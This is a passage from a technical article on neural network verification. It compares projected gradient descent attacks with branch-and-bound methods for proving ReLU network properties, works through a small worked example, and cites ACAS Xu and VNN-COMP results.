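# Labelling neural network instances unsafe: branch and bound compared with projected gradient descent attacks

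## Safe and unsafe instances, and a small network to label

Neural network verification is the task of deciding whether a trained neural network has a stated property for every input in a given set. Early work dealt with networks used as controllers, for instance in aircraft. Later work also covered image classifiers, after researchers found that imperceptible changes to the pixels can change the answers of even very accurate classifiers. Both lines of work are concerned with inputs that no test set contains. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe this history in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

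Two methods are most often used to check whether a network satisfies a property. Projected gradient descent (a PGD attack) looks for an input that breaks the property by following the slope of the network's output downhill. Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and computes a lower bound on the output for each one. The attack can only show that the property fails, while branch and bound can also show that it holds, though sometimes not within the time available. The two methods can therefore label the same problem differently, and comparing their labels requires an exact statement of the problem.

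### Network, region and property

The report on the field's yearly contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), defines an *instance* as a network, a property specification and a timeout. The specification consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A solver may need an hour when the rules allow two minutes, so the timeout can affect whether it finishes, but not the instance's true label.

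The networks here are ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(t, 0): it passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A ReLU network alternates linear steps with ReLUs. In notation close to that of Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for certifying robustness, the computation runs

z₁ = x,  ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + cᵢ,  zᵢ = ReLU(ẑᵢ),

and the last ẑ is the output f(x). Training fixes the weight matrices Wᵢ and the bias vectors cᵢ, and verification treats them as constants. Once it is known which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving 0), f is an ordinary linear function of x. The whole network is thus a patchwork of linear pieces. The difficulty lies in the number of pieces, since n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

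For image classification, the usual region is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around a test image x₀, which is the set of all inputs x with |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j. This region is a box, because each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

The property is that the network still gives the true class, y₀, the highest score. A single number can express this. The *margin* h(x) is a quantity computed from the network's output that is above 0 exactly when the property holds at x, and for classification it is

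h(x) = min over all y ≠ y₀ of [f(x)_y₀ − f(x)_y],

the lead of the true class over its closest rival.

An aircraft example has a different shape. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers explored replacing a lookup table of over 2 GB with 45 small networks of 300 ReLUs each. Every network takes five inputs (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The lowest score wins. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, published formal definitions of ten properties of these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly head-on),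 and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second apart. Under the property, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so a suitable margin is

h(x) = max over the four turning advisories j of [s_clear(x) − s_j(x)].

This property uses a maximum where the classifier's used a minimum, because "clear of conflict" need only lose to at least one turn, whereas the true class must beat *every* rival. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows that any combination of linear inequalities by "and" and "or" can be expressed as a few extra layers on top of the network, because ReLUs can compute maxima: max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). With these layers added, h is itself a network with one output, and only its sign remains to be determined. The same reduction appears earlier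 in a conference paper, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2018).

### The two claims

Write C for the input region. An instance is *unsafe* if

there exists an x in C with h(x) ≤ 0,

and any such x is a *counterexample*. An instance is *safe* if

for every x in C, h(x) > 0.

Each claim is the negation of the other, so every instance has exactly one true label, even if nobody knows it. The label depends on the minimum of h over C. If the minimum is above 0, the instance is safe, and the minimum is the margin by which it is safe. We can label an instance without finding the exact minimum, because one input x in C with h(x) ≤ 0 proves the instance unsafe, and any guaranteed lower bound above 0 proves it safe.

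Showing that an instance is unsafe takes much less evidence than showing that it is safe. To confirm that an instance is unsafe, it is enough to check that the proposed input lies in C, run the network on it once and look at the sign of h. It doesn't matter how the input was found. Testing finitely many inputs cannot establish safety, because C contains infinitely many points and a proof must cover all of them. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark on software, "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Katz and colleagues make the same point about an aircraft system that earlier certification work had run through 1.5 million simulated encounters. In their view, this could not prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour between the simulated points.

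"Unsafe" here means that the stated property fails somewhere in the region, and the failure may or may not matter. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to Property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks they tested. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which may have been a turn.

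Solvers report the labels as "sat" and "unsat". *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the current version of VNN-LIB, the competition's input format. A query declares a network's inputs and outputs and lists assertions about them. It is *satisfiable* if some choice of inputs makes all the assertions true together. By convention the assertions describe a counterexample, so a solver prints "sat" for an unsafe instance and "unsat" for a safe one. Newcomers can easily misread "sat" as "safe". As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the language has no "for every", so whoever writes the query must negate the property by hand. For the classifier, "the true class beats every rival" becomes "some rival does at least as well". If the writer forgets the negation, "sat" means only that the property holds for at least one input, which doesn't show that the instance is safe.

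### Sound, complete and undecided

A method is *sound* if it never calls an unsafe instance safe. It is *complete* if it decides every instance, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. If a method stops without finding a counterexample or a proof, the instance is *undecided* for that method, and a solver prints "unknown" or "timeout".

Two entrants in the 2026 competition illustrate the difference between soundness and completeness. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain tool, runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds on the whole region without dividing it. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it answers "unknown". By design, it is sound but not complete. SobolBox samples the network, refines the samples by optimisation, and answers "unsat" when the resulting range of outputs contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because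 the true range may be wider than the sampled one.

The competition's counts also fit the asymmetry between the two claims. On the main track, Ladner and colleagues credit SuperSimple with 1,007 "sat" (unsafe) and 544 "unsat" (safe) results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, had 1,182 and 1,982. SuperSimple came within 15 per cent of the winner's count on unsafe instances but reached little more than a quarter of it on safe ones. Some of the gap has other causes, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organisers count it on 17 benchmarks against the winner's 24. But neither difference obviously explains why SuperSimple fell so much further behind on proofs than on counterexamples.

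Authors use these words differently. Bunel and colleagues call a method unsound if it can disprove false properties but cannot prove true ones, and a PGD attack is unsound in that sense. Under the definition used here, the attack is sound because it never answers "safe". Errors arise when someone reads "not found" as "safe".

A complete method is guaranteed to settle every instance only if it has unlimited time. Katz and colleagues proved their method complete, but it timed out on 4 of the 45 networks for Property 1 and on the only network they tried for Property 7. They also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every instance is unlikely. The guarantee also depends on exact arithmetic. Their proofs are about real numbers, but their program used floating-point numbers, which carry rounding errors, and they say their safeguards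 against these errors do not guarantee soundness. Roy and colleagues describe the same mismatch across the field, where networks usually run in finite precision but solvers often analyze them as if they ran on real numbers.

An undecided instance still has a true label, but the competition's scoring discourages guessing it. A correct answer, whether safe or unsafe, scores 10 points, an undecided instance scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75 per cent of its guesses are correct.

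### A network with one input

A network small enough to check by hand makes it possible to compare both methods with a known truth. Take

h(x) = b + 0.3x − 6·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 12·ReLU(x − 0.85), on −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The region is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around 0, and the output is already a margin, so the property is h(x) > 0. The constant b is either 0.5 or 0.7, which gives two instances. A third ReLU can represent the term 0.3x so that the network fits the layered form exactly. Since x + 1 is never negative on the region, ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1 there, and 0.3x equals 0.3·ReLU(x + 1) − 0.3. The network then has one input, three hidden units and one output. The query for each instance asserts that the input is at least −1, the input is at most 1, and the output is at most 0.

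The graph of h has three straight segments, which form a long ramp followed by a narrow notch. From −1 to 0.7, both of the written ReLUs are off and h rises with slope 0.3. At 0.7 the unit with weight −6 switches on, and the slope drops to −5.7. At 0.85 the unit with weight 12 also switches on, and the slope becomes +6.3.

| x | h(x) with b = 0.5 | h(x) with b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
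| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 0.85 | −0.145 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A function made of straight segments takes its lowest value at a corner or at an end of the interval. The four values at −1, 0.7, 0.85 and 1 are therefore enough for a proof, and the row for 0 only shows the ramp. The minimum is at x = 0.85 for both values of b. It is −0.145 when b = 0.5, so that instance is unsafe, and 0.055 when b = 0.7, so that instance is safe. The label changes at b = 0.645. Both minima are too far from 0 for ordinary rounding error to change either label.

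This shortcut does not work for networks of practical size. Here only two ReLUs can switch, producing three segments. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, so listing every corner of its graph is infeasible.

The counterexamples in the unsafe instance occupy only 2.4 per cent of the region. As x increases into the notch, h falls to 0 at x = 0.7 + 0.71/5.7, about 0.8246, and it rises back to 0 at x = 0.85 + 0.145/6.3, about 0.8730. Every counterexample lies between those two points. A test at eleven evenly spaced inputs (−1, −0.8 and so on up to 1) misses them all, because none of those inputs lies between 0.8 and 1. A test at a hundred random inputs would miss them all about one time in twelve. With b = 0.7 the instance is safe, so the same tests would correctly find no counterexamples, and a test that finds none cannot distinguish the two instances.

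The graph also has a low point at the left end of the interval. With b = 0.5, h is 0.2 at x = −1, lower than anywhere else except in and around the notch. This point does not make the instance unsafe, because h is still above 0, but the attack can follow the ramp down to it and stop there. Branch and bound avoids this problem because it has to account for the whole interval before it answers "safe". Changing b moves the graph up or down without changing its slopes.

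The table below lists the answers that each method can return on an instance such as these, with what each answer establishes.

| Method | Answer | What the answer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | Unsafe, with an input x | The instance is unsafe, provided that x lies in the region and h(x) ≤ 0 on re-evaluation |
| PGD attack | Not found | Nothing about the label; these particular runs met no counterexample |
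| Branch and bound | Unsafe ("sat"), with an input x | The same as an "unsafe" from the attack, under the same check |
| Branch and bound | Safe ("unsat") | h(x) > 0 for every x in the region, provided that the bounds are sound and rounding errors have not spoiled them |
| Branch and bound | Undecided ("unknown" or "timeout") | Nothing about the label; any counterexample must lie in the cases still open |

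## Searching for a counterexample with projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent searches for a counterexample by changing an input step by step, choosing each change from the gradient of h, which is the list of h's slopes with respect to each input value. The standard version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They took the repeated step from earlier work by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, ran it from many random starting points, and argued that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

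### The algorithm

The user chooses a step size α, a number of steps K and a number of restarts N. The attack then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a starting point x⁰ from the region C, with every point equally likely. If h(x⁰) ≤ 0, stop and answer "unsafe" with x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient ∇h(xᵏ) at the current point xᵏ.
3. Move every input value by α in the direction that lowers h.
4. If the result lies outside C, replace it with the nearest point of C. The new point is xᵏ⁺¹.
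5. If h(xᵏ⁺¹) ≤ 0, stop and answer "unsafe" with xᵏ⁺¹.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until the run has taken K steps, then return to line 1 for the next restart. After N restarts, answer "not found".

Lines 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π_C(xᵏ − α·sign(∇h(xᵏ))).

Here sign gives +1 for a positive slope, −1 for a negative slope and 0 for a slope of 0, and Π_C projects a point back into the region. Mądry and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign because they raise a loss instead of lowering a margin.

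The sign step suits an ℓ∞ ball because each input value can change independently of the others. If h were linear, moving every value by the full α in the right direction would lower h the most. Using only the sign also makes the step size independent of the gradient's magnitude, which, as Mądry and colleagues note, makes α easier to choose. Projection onto a box takes little computation, since it only resets any value that has passed a limit to that limit. Most of the computation goes into the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a full attack needs N × K gradients.

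### Three runs on the small network

In the one-input network with b = 0.5, the counterexamples lie between about 0.8246 and 0.8730. A run that starts at 0 with α = 0.1 begins on the long ramp, where the slope is 0.3. Because h decreases to the left, the point moves to −0.1, −0.2 and so on, and reaches −1 after ten steps. The eleventh step would lead to −1.1, but the projection returns the point to −1. It stays there, with h = 0.2, and the attack finds no counterexample. A different step size would not help, because the slope is positive everywhere to the left of 0.7 and every step leads away from the notch.

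A start at 0.9 is much more promising, because it lies on the right-hand wall of the notch. But with α = 0.1, the first step leads to 0.8, on the opposite wall, where h = 0.14. The slope there is −5.7, so the next step leads back to 0.9, where h = 0.17. The run alternates between these two points until it ends, stepping over the counterexamples each time. With α = 0.05, the first step from 0.9 lands on 0.85, where h = −0.145, and the attack returns "unsafe".

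The successful run also shows why line 5 tests every point. If the run continued, its next step would leave the notch again and land at 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which slope the program uses at the corner. A program that examined only the last point could therefore miss the counterexample. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports this fault in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks.

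### Which quantity to lower

The algorithm above lowers the margin h. For classifiers, many programs instead raise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The two often lead in similar directions, but the cross-entropy gradient can vanish. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

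(p_y − 1)·∇f_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ·∇fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the score of class i. If the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms are tiny. Single-precision arithmetic can round them to exactly 0, and then the sign is 0 and the point does not move. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein ran the test in reverse, dividing the scores of one image classifier by factors of up to 1,000. An attack that had been ineffective on the original scores gave a much more accurate picture on the rescaled ones.

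The margin does not have this weakness. Its sign decides the label, and it exists even for properties that involve no true class, such as those of the aircraft networks. Its measured advantage over cross-entropy is modest. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the two losses did about equally well on most networks, with the margin slightly ahead on some. In the experiments of *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the margin was more reliable on average, but cross-entropy did better on some networks, and runs that switched between the two losses beat runs with either one alone. The margin is a sensible default, and cross-entropy is worth trying when attacks with the margin find no counterexample.

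Croce and Hein proposed a third option, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores so that rescaling the scores does not change the loss. They compared the losses by *attack accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Over 43 networks, attack accuracy under their version of PGD averaged 54.0 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.5 per cent with the margin and 48.5 per cent with DLR. On individual networks, the margin was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

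### One rival class or all of them

The gradient of a classifier's margin depends only on the rival class that is closest at the current point, and that class may never overtake the true class. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input, three classes and linear scores. Moving right brings class 1's score closer to the true class's score, but never above it within the region. Moving left brings class 2's score above it. Gradient descent therefore finds a counterexample if it starts in the left half of the region, but stops at the right edge without finding one if it starts in the right half. Two random starts find a counterexample with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75 per cent, whereas two runs that each target a different rival class always find one.

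Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack lowers f_y₀ − f_t for a different rival class t at each restart. They prove that one run per rival finds the worst input for a linear network and a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a box does). This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, and they construct cases in which the ordinary margin does better. They also compared the two attacks using the same number of gradient computations. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy under attack was 44.05 per cent with MultiTargeted and 44.51 per cent with the ordinary attack. On a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21 per cent compared with 88.43 per cent for MultiTargeted. They attribute the difference to the CIFAR-10 network being close to linear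 around its test images, while the MNIST network is not.

The plan does not work for every property. A counterexample to Property 3 of the aircraft networks must give "clear of conflict" a score no higher than any turn's, so targeting one advisory at a time is not enough.

### Step size, steps and restarts

A fixed step size may not bring the point to a minimum even on a simple valley, as in the run between 0.8 and 0.9. A very small step avoids this, but the run may end before the point reaches the minimum. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) therefore adjusts the step size automatically, and the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the region. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has stalled. After each halving it returns to the best point so far. It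 also adds momentum, so each move carries over part of the previous one.

On the small network with b = 0.5, and without momentum to keep the arithmetic simple, a 100-step run of this kind from 0.9 starts with a step size of 2. It halves the step size at each of the first five checkpoints, down to 0.0625. The next step moves from 0.9 to 0.8375, where h is about −0.074, so the smaller step size lets the search from 0.9 now succeed. The run from 0 still fails because its first step moves to −1, which remains the best point found, and every later return is to that point.

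Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on the same 43 networks. APGD beat the best of the six on 37 networks with the margin as the loss, and on 32 with cross-entropy. Most of the exceptions were networks on which a fixed step of 2ε worked best, probably because their gradients were misleading and such large jumps act like a random search. Gowal and colleagues also advise against a single fixed setting, having found that the popular combination of cross-entropy, the sign step and a constant α of about ε/10 was not the best choice on any network they tested. They start with the margin as the loss, Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step for each input value), and a step size that falls tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters.

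The number of steps limits how far a run can move, since K steps of size α change each value by at most Kα. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01. Forty steps change each value by at most 0.4, but the region is 0.6 wide, so a run that starts near one side may not reach the other. Their results show the effect of both steps and restarts.

| Steps | Restarts | Attack accuracy |
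|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Twenty restarts of 40 steps helped more than raising one run to 100 steps, but took eight times as much computation. Gowal and colleagues found no general rule for dividing limited computing time between restarts and steps. They suggest tuning the loss, optimiser and step size with a single restart, then using any remaining time for more restarts.

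The step size, number of steps and number of restarts can change the result greatly. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked an MNIST network trained to keep its scores small. Under an attack with the usual settings, the network still classified 70.6 per cent of images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 39.0 per cent with more and larger steps, and to 5.0 per cent with 10,000 restarts. They recommend searching systematically over step sizes and step counts, and using many restarts.

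### Adding other attacks

Settings that suit one network can fail on another, and few users will tune an attack for every network. Croce and Hein's answer is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with a version of DLR that pursues one rival at a time, for nine rivals.
- FAB, which uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. It also runs against nine rivals.
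- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 evaluations of the network.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds a counterexample. Combining the attacks helps because they fail in different cases. On 49 networks from published defence papers, Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best of the four on that network. On its worst network, APGD with cross-entropy fell 89 points short of the best attack, Square Attack 70, FAB 59 and APGD with DLR just under 12. Yet Square Attack was the strongest of the four on most of the MNIST networks. Even when two attacks reach similar totals, they may succeed on different inputs, so the combination can find more counterexamples than either alone.

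AutoAttack gave a lower attack accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded 10 points. On the remaining network, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps and gave an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended networks, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a search program to choose how to combine the same attacks. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Like a single PGD run, AutoAttack can return only "unsafe" or "not found".

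### How often every restart misses

On the small network we can calculate how much restarts help. Suppose that b = 0.5 and that α is at most 0.048, slightly less than the width of the interval of counterexamples, so that no step can jump over it. Every start above 0.7 leads to a counterexample, given enough steps, and every start below 0.7 leads to −1. The successful starts cover 0.3 of an interval of length 2, or 15 per cent. The restarts are independent, so all n of them miss with probability 0.85ⁿ, which is about 20 per cent for 10 restarts and 4 per cent for 20.

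Following the gradient works better than guessing, since ten random inputs without gradient steps would include no counterexample about 78 per cent of the time.

In general, let p be the probability that one restart finds a counterexample. Then

P(all n restarts miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The value of p depends on both the instance and the settings. On the same network with α = 0.1, many runs that start above 0.7 end up alternating across the notch, as the run from 0.9 did. Slightly less than half of the starts above 0.7 still succeed, so p falls to about 7.3 per cent, and the probability that 20 restarts all miss rises from 4 to 22 per cent.

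In a network with thousands of inputs, p can be far smaller. If p = 10⁻⁶, then 1,000 restarts all miss with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. Reducing that probability to 5 per cent would take roughly three million restarts. In *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Jaeckle (2022) criticises this procedure as wasteful because each restart uses no information from earlier failed runs, and he trains a second network to narrow the search. A better search raises p, but the formula still applies whenever the restarts are independent.

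### Why "not found" supports no label

On the safe instance, with b = 0.7, the slopes are the same, so a run from 0 visits the same points as before and ends at −1. The only difference is that h is 0.4 there instead of 0.2, and both values are above 0.

| Start | α | Path | Lowest h, b = 0.5 (unsafe) | Lowest h, b = 0.7 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Left to −1, then stays | 0.2: not found | 0.4: not found |
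| 0.9 | 0.1 | Alternates between 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.14: not found | 0.34: not found |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | Reaches 0.85 on the first step | −0.145: unsafe | 0.055: not found |

The first two runs alone do not show which instance is safe. Finding a higher lowest value of h on one instance does not settle it either, because the runs may miss the point where h is smallest, whether the instance is safe or unsafe.

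Failed restarts make it more likely that an instance is safe, but how much more depends on p, the probability that a single restart finds a counterexample on an unsafe instance. All n restarts are certain to fail on a safe instance, and they fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ on an unsafe one. With p = 0.15, twenty failures are about 26 times as likely if the instance is safe as if it is unsafe, which is substantial evidence. With p = 10⁻⁶, a thousand failures are only 1.001 times as likely, which is practically no evidence.

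Failed runs of the attack give only an upper bound on p, the probability that a single run succeeds. After 1,000 failures, a p above 0.003 is implausible, because it would have produced at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. But an instance can have a much smaller p and still be unsafe. Success rates on other instances are a poor estimate of p, because attacks tend to succeed on instances where p is large.

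The best empirical evidence for trusting the attack comes from Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. If that held generally, a few restarts would work nearly as well as many. But they concede that their experiments do not exclude isolated points with a much higher loss. If each restart had a 10⁻⁶ probability of finding a counterexample, 100,000 restarts would still miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Mosbach and colleagues, working with differently trained networks, found images for which PGD reached a counterexample only from a good starting point.

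Pintor and colleagues devised six checks for known faults in attacks, such as vanishing gradients and runs that stop while the loss is still improving, but they warn that an attack can pass all six and still miss a counterexample that a stronger attack would find. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that even an impractically large number of steps or samples can hardly guarantee finding a counterexample, because the attack does not search the region systematically.

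## Proving or refuting the property with branch and bound

Branch and bound has to account for the whole region, whereas a failed attack leaves most of it unexamined. It divides the region into *cases*, and divides a case again whenever the lower bound on h there is not above 0, because smaller cases usually have tighter bounds. The general method dates from 1960 and is common in optimisation. Bunel and colleagues showed in their conference paper that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of it.

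### The algorithm

The search starts with a single case, the whole region C, and each split adds one condition.

```
open cases = [C]
while there are open cases:
    if the time limit has passed: answer "undecided"
    take one case S off the list
    compute a lower bound L on h over S, and a candidate input x
    if L > 0: discard S and go on to the next case
    if x lies in C and h(x) ≤ 0: answer "unsafe" with x
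    split S into two smaller cases and add both to the list
answer "safe"
```

To compute L, verifiers usually replace the network with a *relaxation*, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and usually some extra ones. L is the lowest output the relaxation allows, and the candidate x is the input where that output occurs. The real h can't fall below L, because the relaxation includes all of the network's real behaviour. But L may be far below the true minimum, and h may be positive at the candidate.

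Bunel and colleagues also give a longer version that computes the minimum of h by updating an upper and a lower bound on it until the two meet. The shorter version only labels the instance, so it compares every bound with 0.

The pseudocode does not specify which case to take next, how to compute the bound, or how to split a case. The order of the cases mainly affects how soon the search finds a counterexample. The bounding and splitting methods largely determine whether the search can finish a proof in the time available.

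### Bounds from intervals and straight lines

In the small network, let A be the ReLU that switches on at 0.7 and B the one that switches on at 0.85, so that

h(x) = b + 0.3x − 6A + 12B, with A = ReLU(x − 0.7) and B = ReLU(x − 0.85).

The cheapest bound comes from interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network one layer at a time. If each zₖ lies between lₖ and uₖ, the sum Σ wₖzₖ + c is at least

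Σ over wₖ > 0 of wₖlₖ + Σ over wₖ < 0 of wₖuₖ + c,

and exchanging l and u gives the highest value. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

On −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the term 0.3x is at least −0.3. A is at most 0.3, so −6A is at least −1.8, and 12B is at least 0. The interval bound is therefore b − 2.1. When b = 0.5, the bound is −1.6 and the true minimum is −0.145. The bound is loose because it adds the lowest value of 0.3x, which occurs at x = −1, to the lowest value of −6A, which occurs at x = 1.

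A linear relaxation keeps track of x. Suppose that the input t of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and equals t, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off and equals 0. Neither case needs a relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is *unstable*, and two straight lines enclose it:

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on this range, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin. The lower bound on h uses the lower line for ReLUs with positive weights and the upper line for those with negative weights.

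A has the weight −6, and its input runs from −1.7 to 0.3. Its upper line is 0.3(x − 0.7 + 1.7)/2, which simplifies to 0.15(x + 1). B has the weight 12, and with α = 0 its lower line is simply 0. Together these give

h(x) ≥ b + 0.3x − 0.9(x + 1) = b − 0.9 − 0.6x.

This line is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −1.0 for b = 0.5. The true value of h there is 0.8, so the candidate is *spurious*, meaning it minimises the relaxation but does not violate the property.

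With b = 0.7 the same calculation gives a bound of −0.8, again at x = 1, where the true h is 1.0. Both instances have a negative bound, yet one of them is safe. A negative bound shows only that the relaxation allows an output below 0, which the real network may never produce. Labelling an instance "unsafe" therefore requires a concrete input x in C with h(x) ≤ 0.

For networks with more layers, a method named CROWN applies the same lines from the output backwards. It writes h as a linear function of the last layer of ReLUs, replaces each unstable ReLU with the line that its sign requires, substitutes the linear step before it, and repeats this until only the input remains. The result is a bound of the form a·x + c. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, its minimum is

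a·x₀ + c − ε·Σ|aⱼ|,

which takes almost no time to compute. The ranges [l, u] of the inner ReLUs can come from the same procedure, with each ReLU's input in the role of the output.

### Choosing better slopes

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a program can search for the slopes that raise the bound the most. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient ascent, a technique now known as α-CROWN. The bound is valid at every step, so a poor run, unlike a poor run of a PGD attack, only leaves the bound looser than it could be.

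In the small network, the best slope for B over the whole region is 0.05, which raises the bound from −1.0 to −0.91 when b = 0.5. The improvement is small because most of the looseness comes from A's upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

Another method keeps all the straight-line constraints on each ReLU at once, namely ReLU(t) ≥ 0, ReLU(t) ≥ t and the upper line. These three lines form a triangle. Finding the lowest output they allow is a *linear program* (LP), a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which existing solvers can solve exactly. The LP bound for b = 0.5 is also −0.91, because the best slopes always give the same bound as the LP if the ranges [l, u] of the inner ReLUs are fixed.

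Xu and colleagues found that optimised slopes can give tighter bounds than an LP in deeper networks. The slopes in earlier layers affect the ranges of later ReLUs, and narrower ranges make smaller triangles. Gradient ascent can improve the ranges and the final bound together. An LP needs fixed ranges, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

The LP minimum for the small network is at x = 0.85, which is a true counterexample when b = 0.5. A search that tested this candidate would return "unsafe" before splitting. When b = 0.7, the LP bound is −0.71 at the same input, but h is 0.055 there, so the search has to continue.

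### The search on the small network

A search that uses α = 0 for the whole region, and the best slope after each split, proceeds as follows.

| Case | Bound, b = 0.5 | Bound, b = 0.7 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | The candidate x = 1 is spurious: split at 0.7 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Discard |
| 0.7 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −0.145 | 0.055 | b = 0.7: discard and answer "safe". b = 0.5: split at 0.85 |
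| 0.7 ≤ x ≤ 0.85 | −0.145 | not needed | The candidate x = 0.85 has h = −0.145: answer "unsafe" |

To the left of 0.7, both ReLUs are off, so h needs no relaxation. The bound is therefore the exact minimum of h on that side, b − 0.3, which occurs at the low point where the attack got stuck.

To the right of 0.7, A is always on and only B is unstable. With a lower slope of α on B,

h(x) ≥ b + 4.2 − 5.7x + 12α(x − 0.85).

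If α = 0.475, the terms in x cancel and the bound is b − 0.645 for every x in the case. For b = 0.7 this is 0.055, so one split is enough to prove the instance safe. The bound is −0.8 with α = 0 and −0.89 with α = 1, so a search with either slope would need another split.

For b = 0.5 the bound is −0.145, which happens to be the exact minimum of h, but it does not settle the label. The bounding line is flat, so it does not single out a candidate counterexample. If the program tests either end of the case, it finds h = 0.71 at x = 0.7 or h = 0.8 at x = 1, and neither is a counterexample. The midpoint happens to be 0.85, so a program that tested midpoints would finish here. Splitting at 0.85 also fixes B. On the left half, h is then b + 4.2 − 5.7x, which is smallest at x = 0.85, and running the network on that input confirms the counterexample.

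### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

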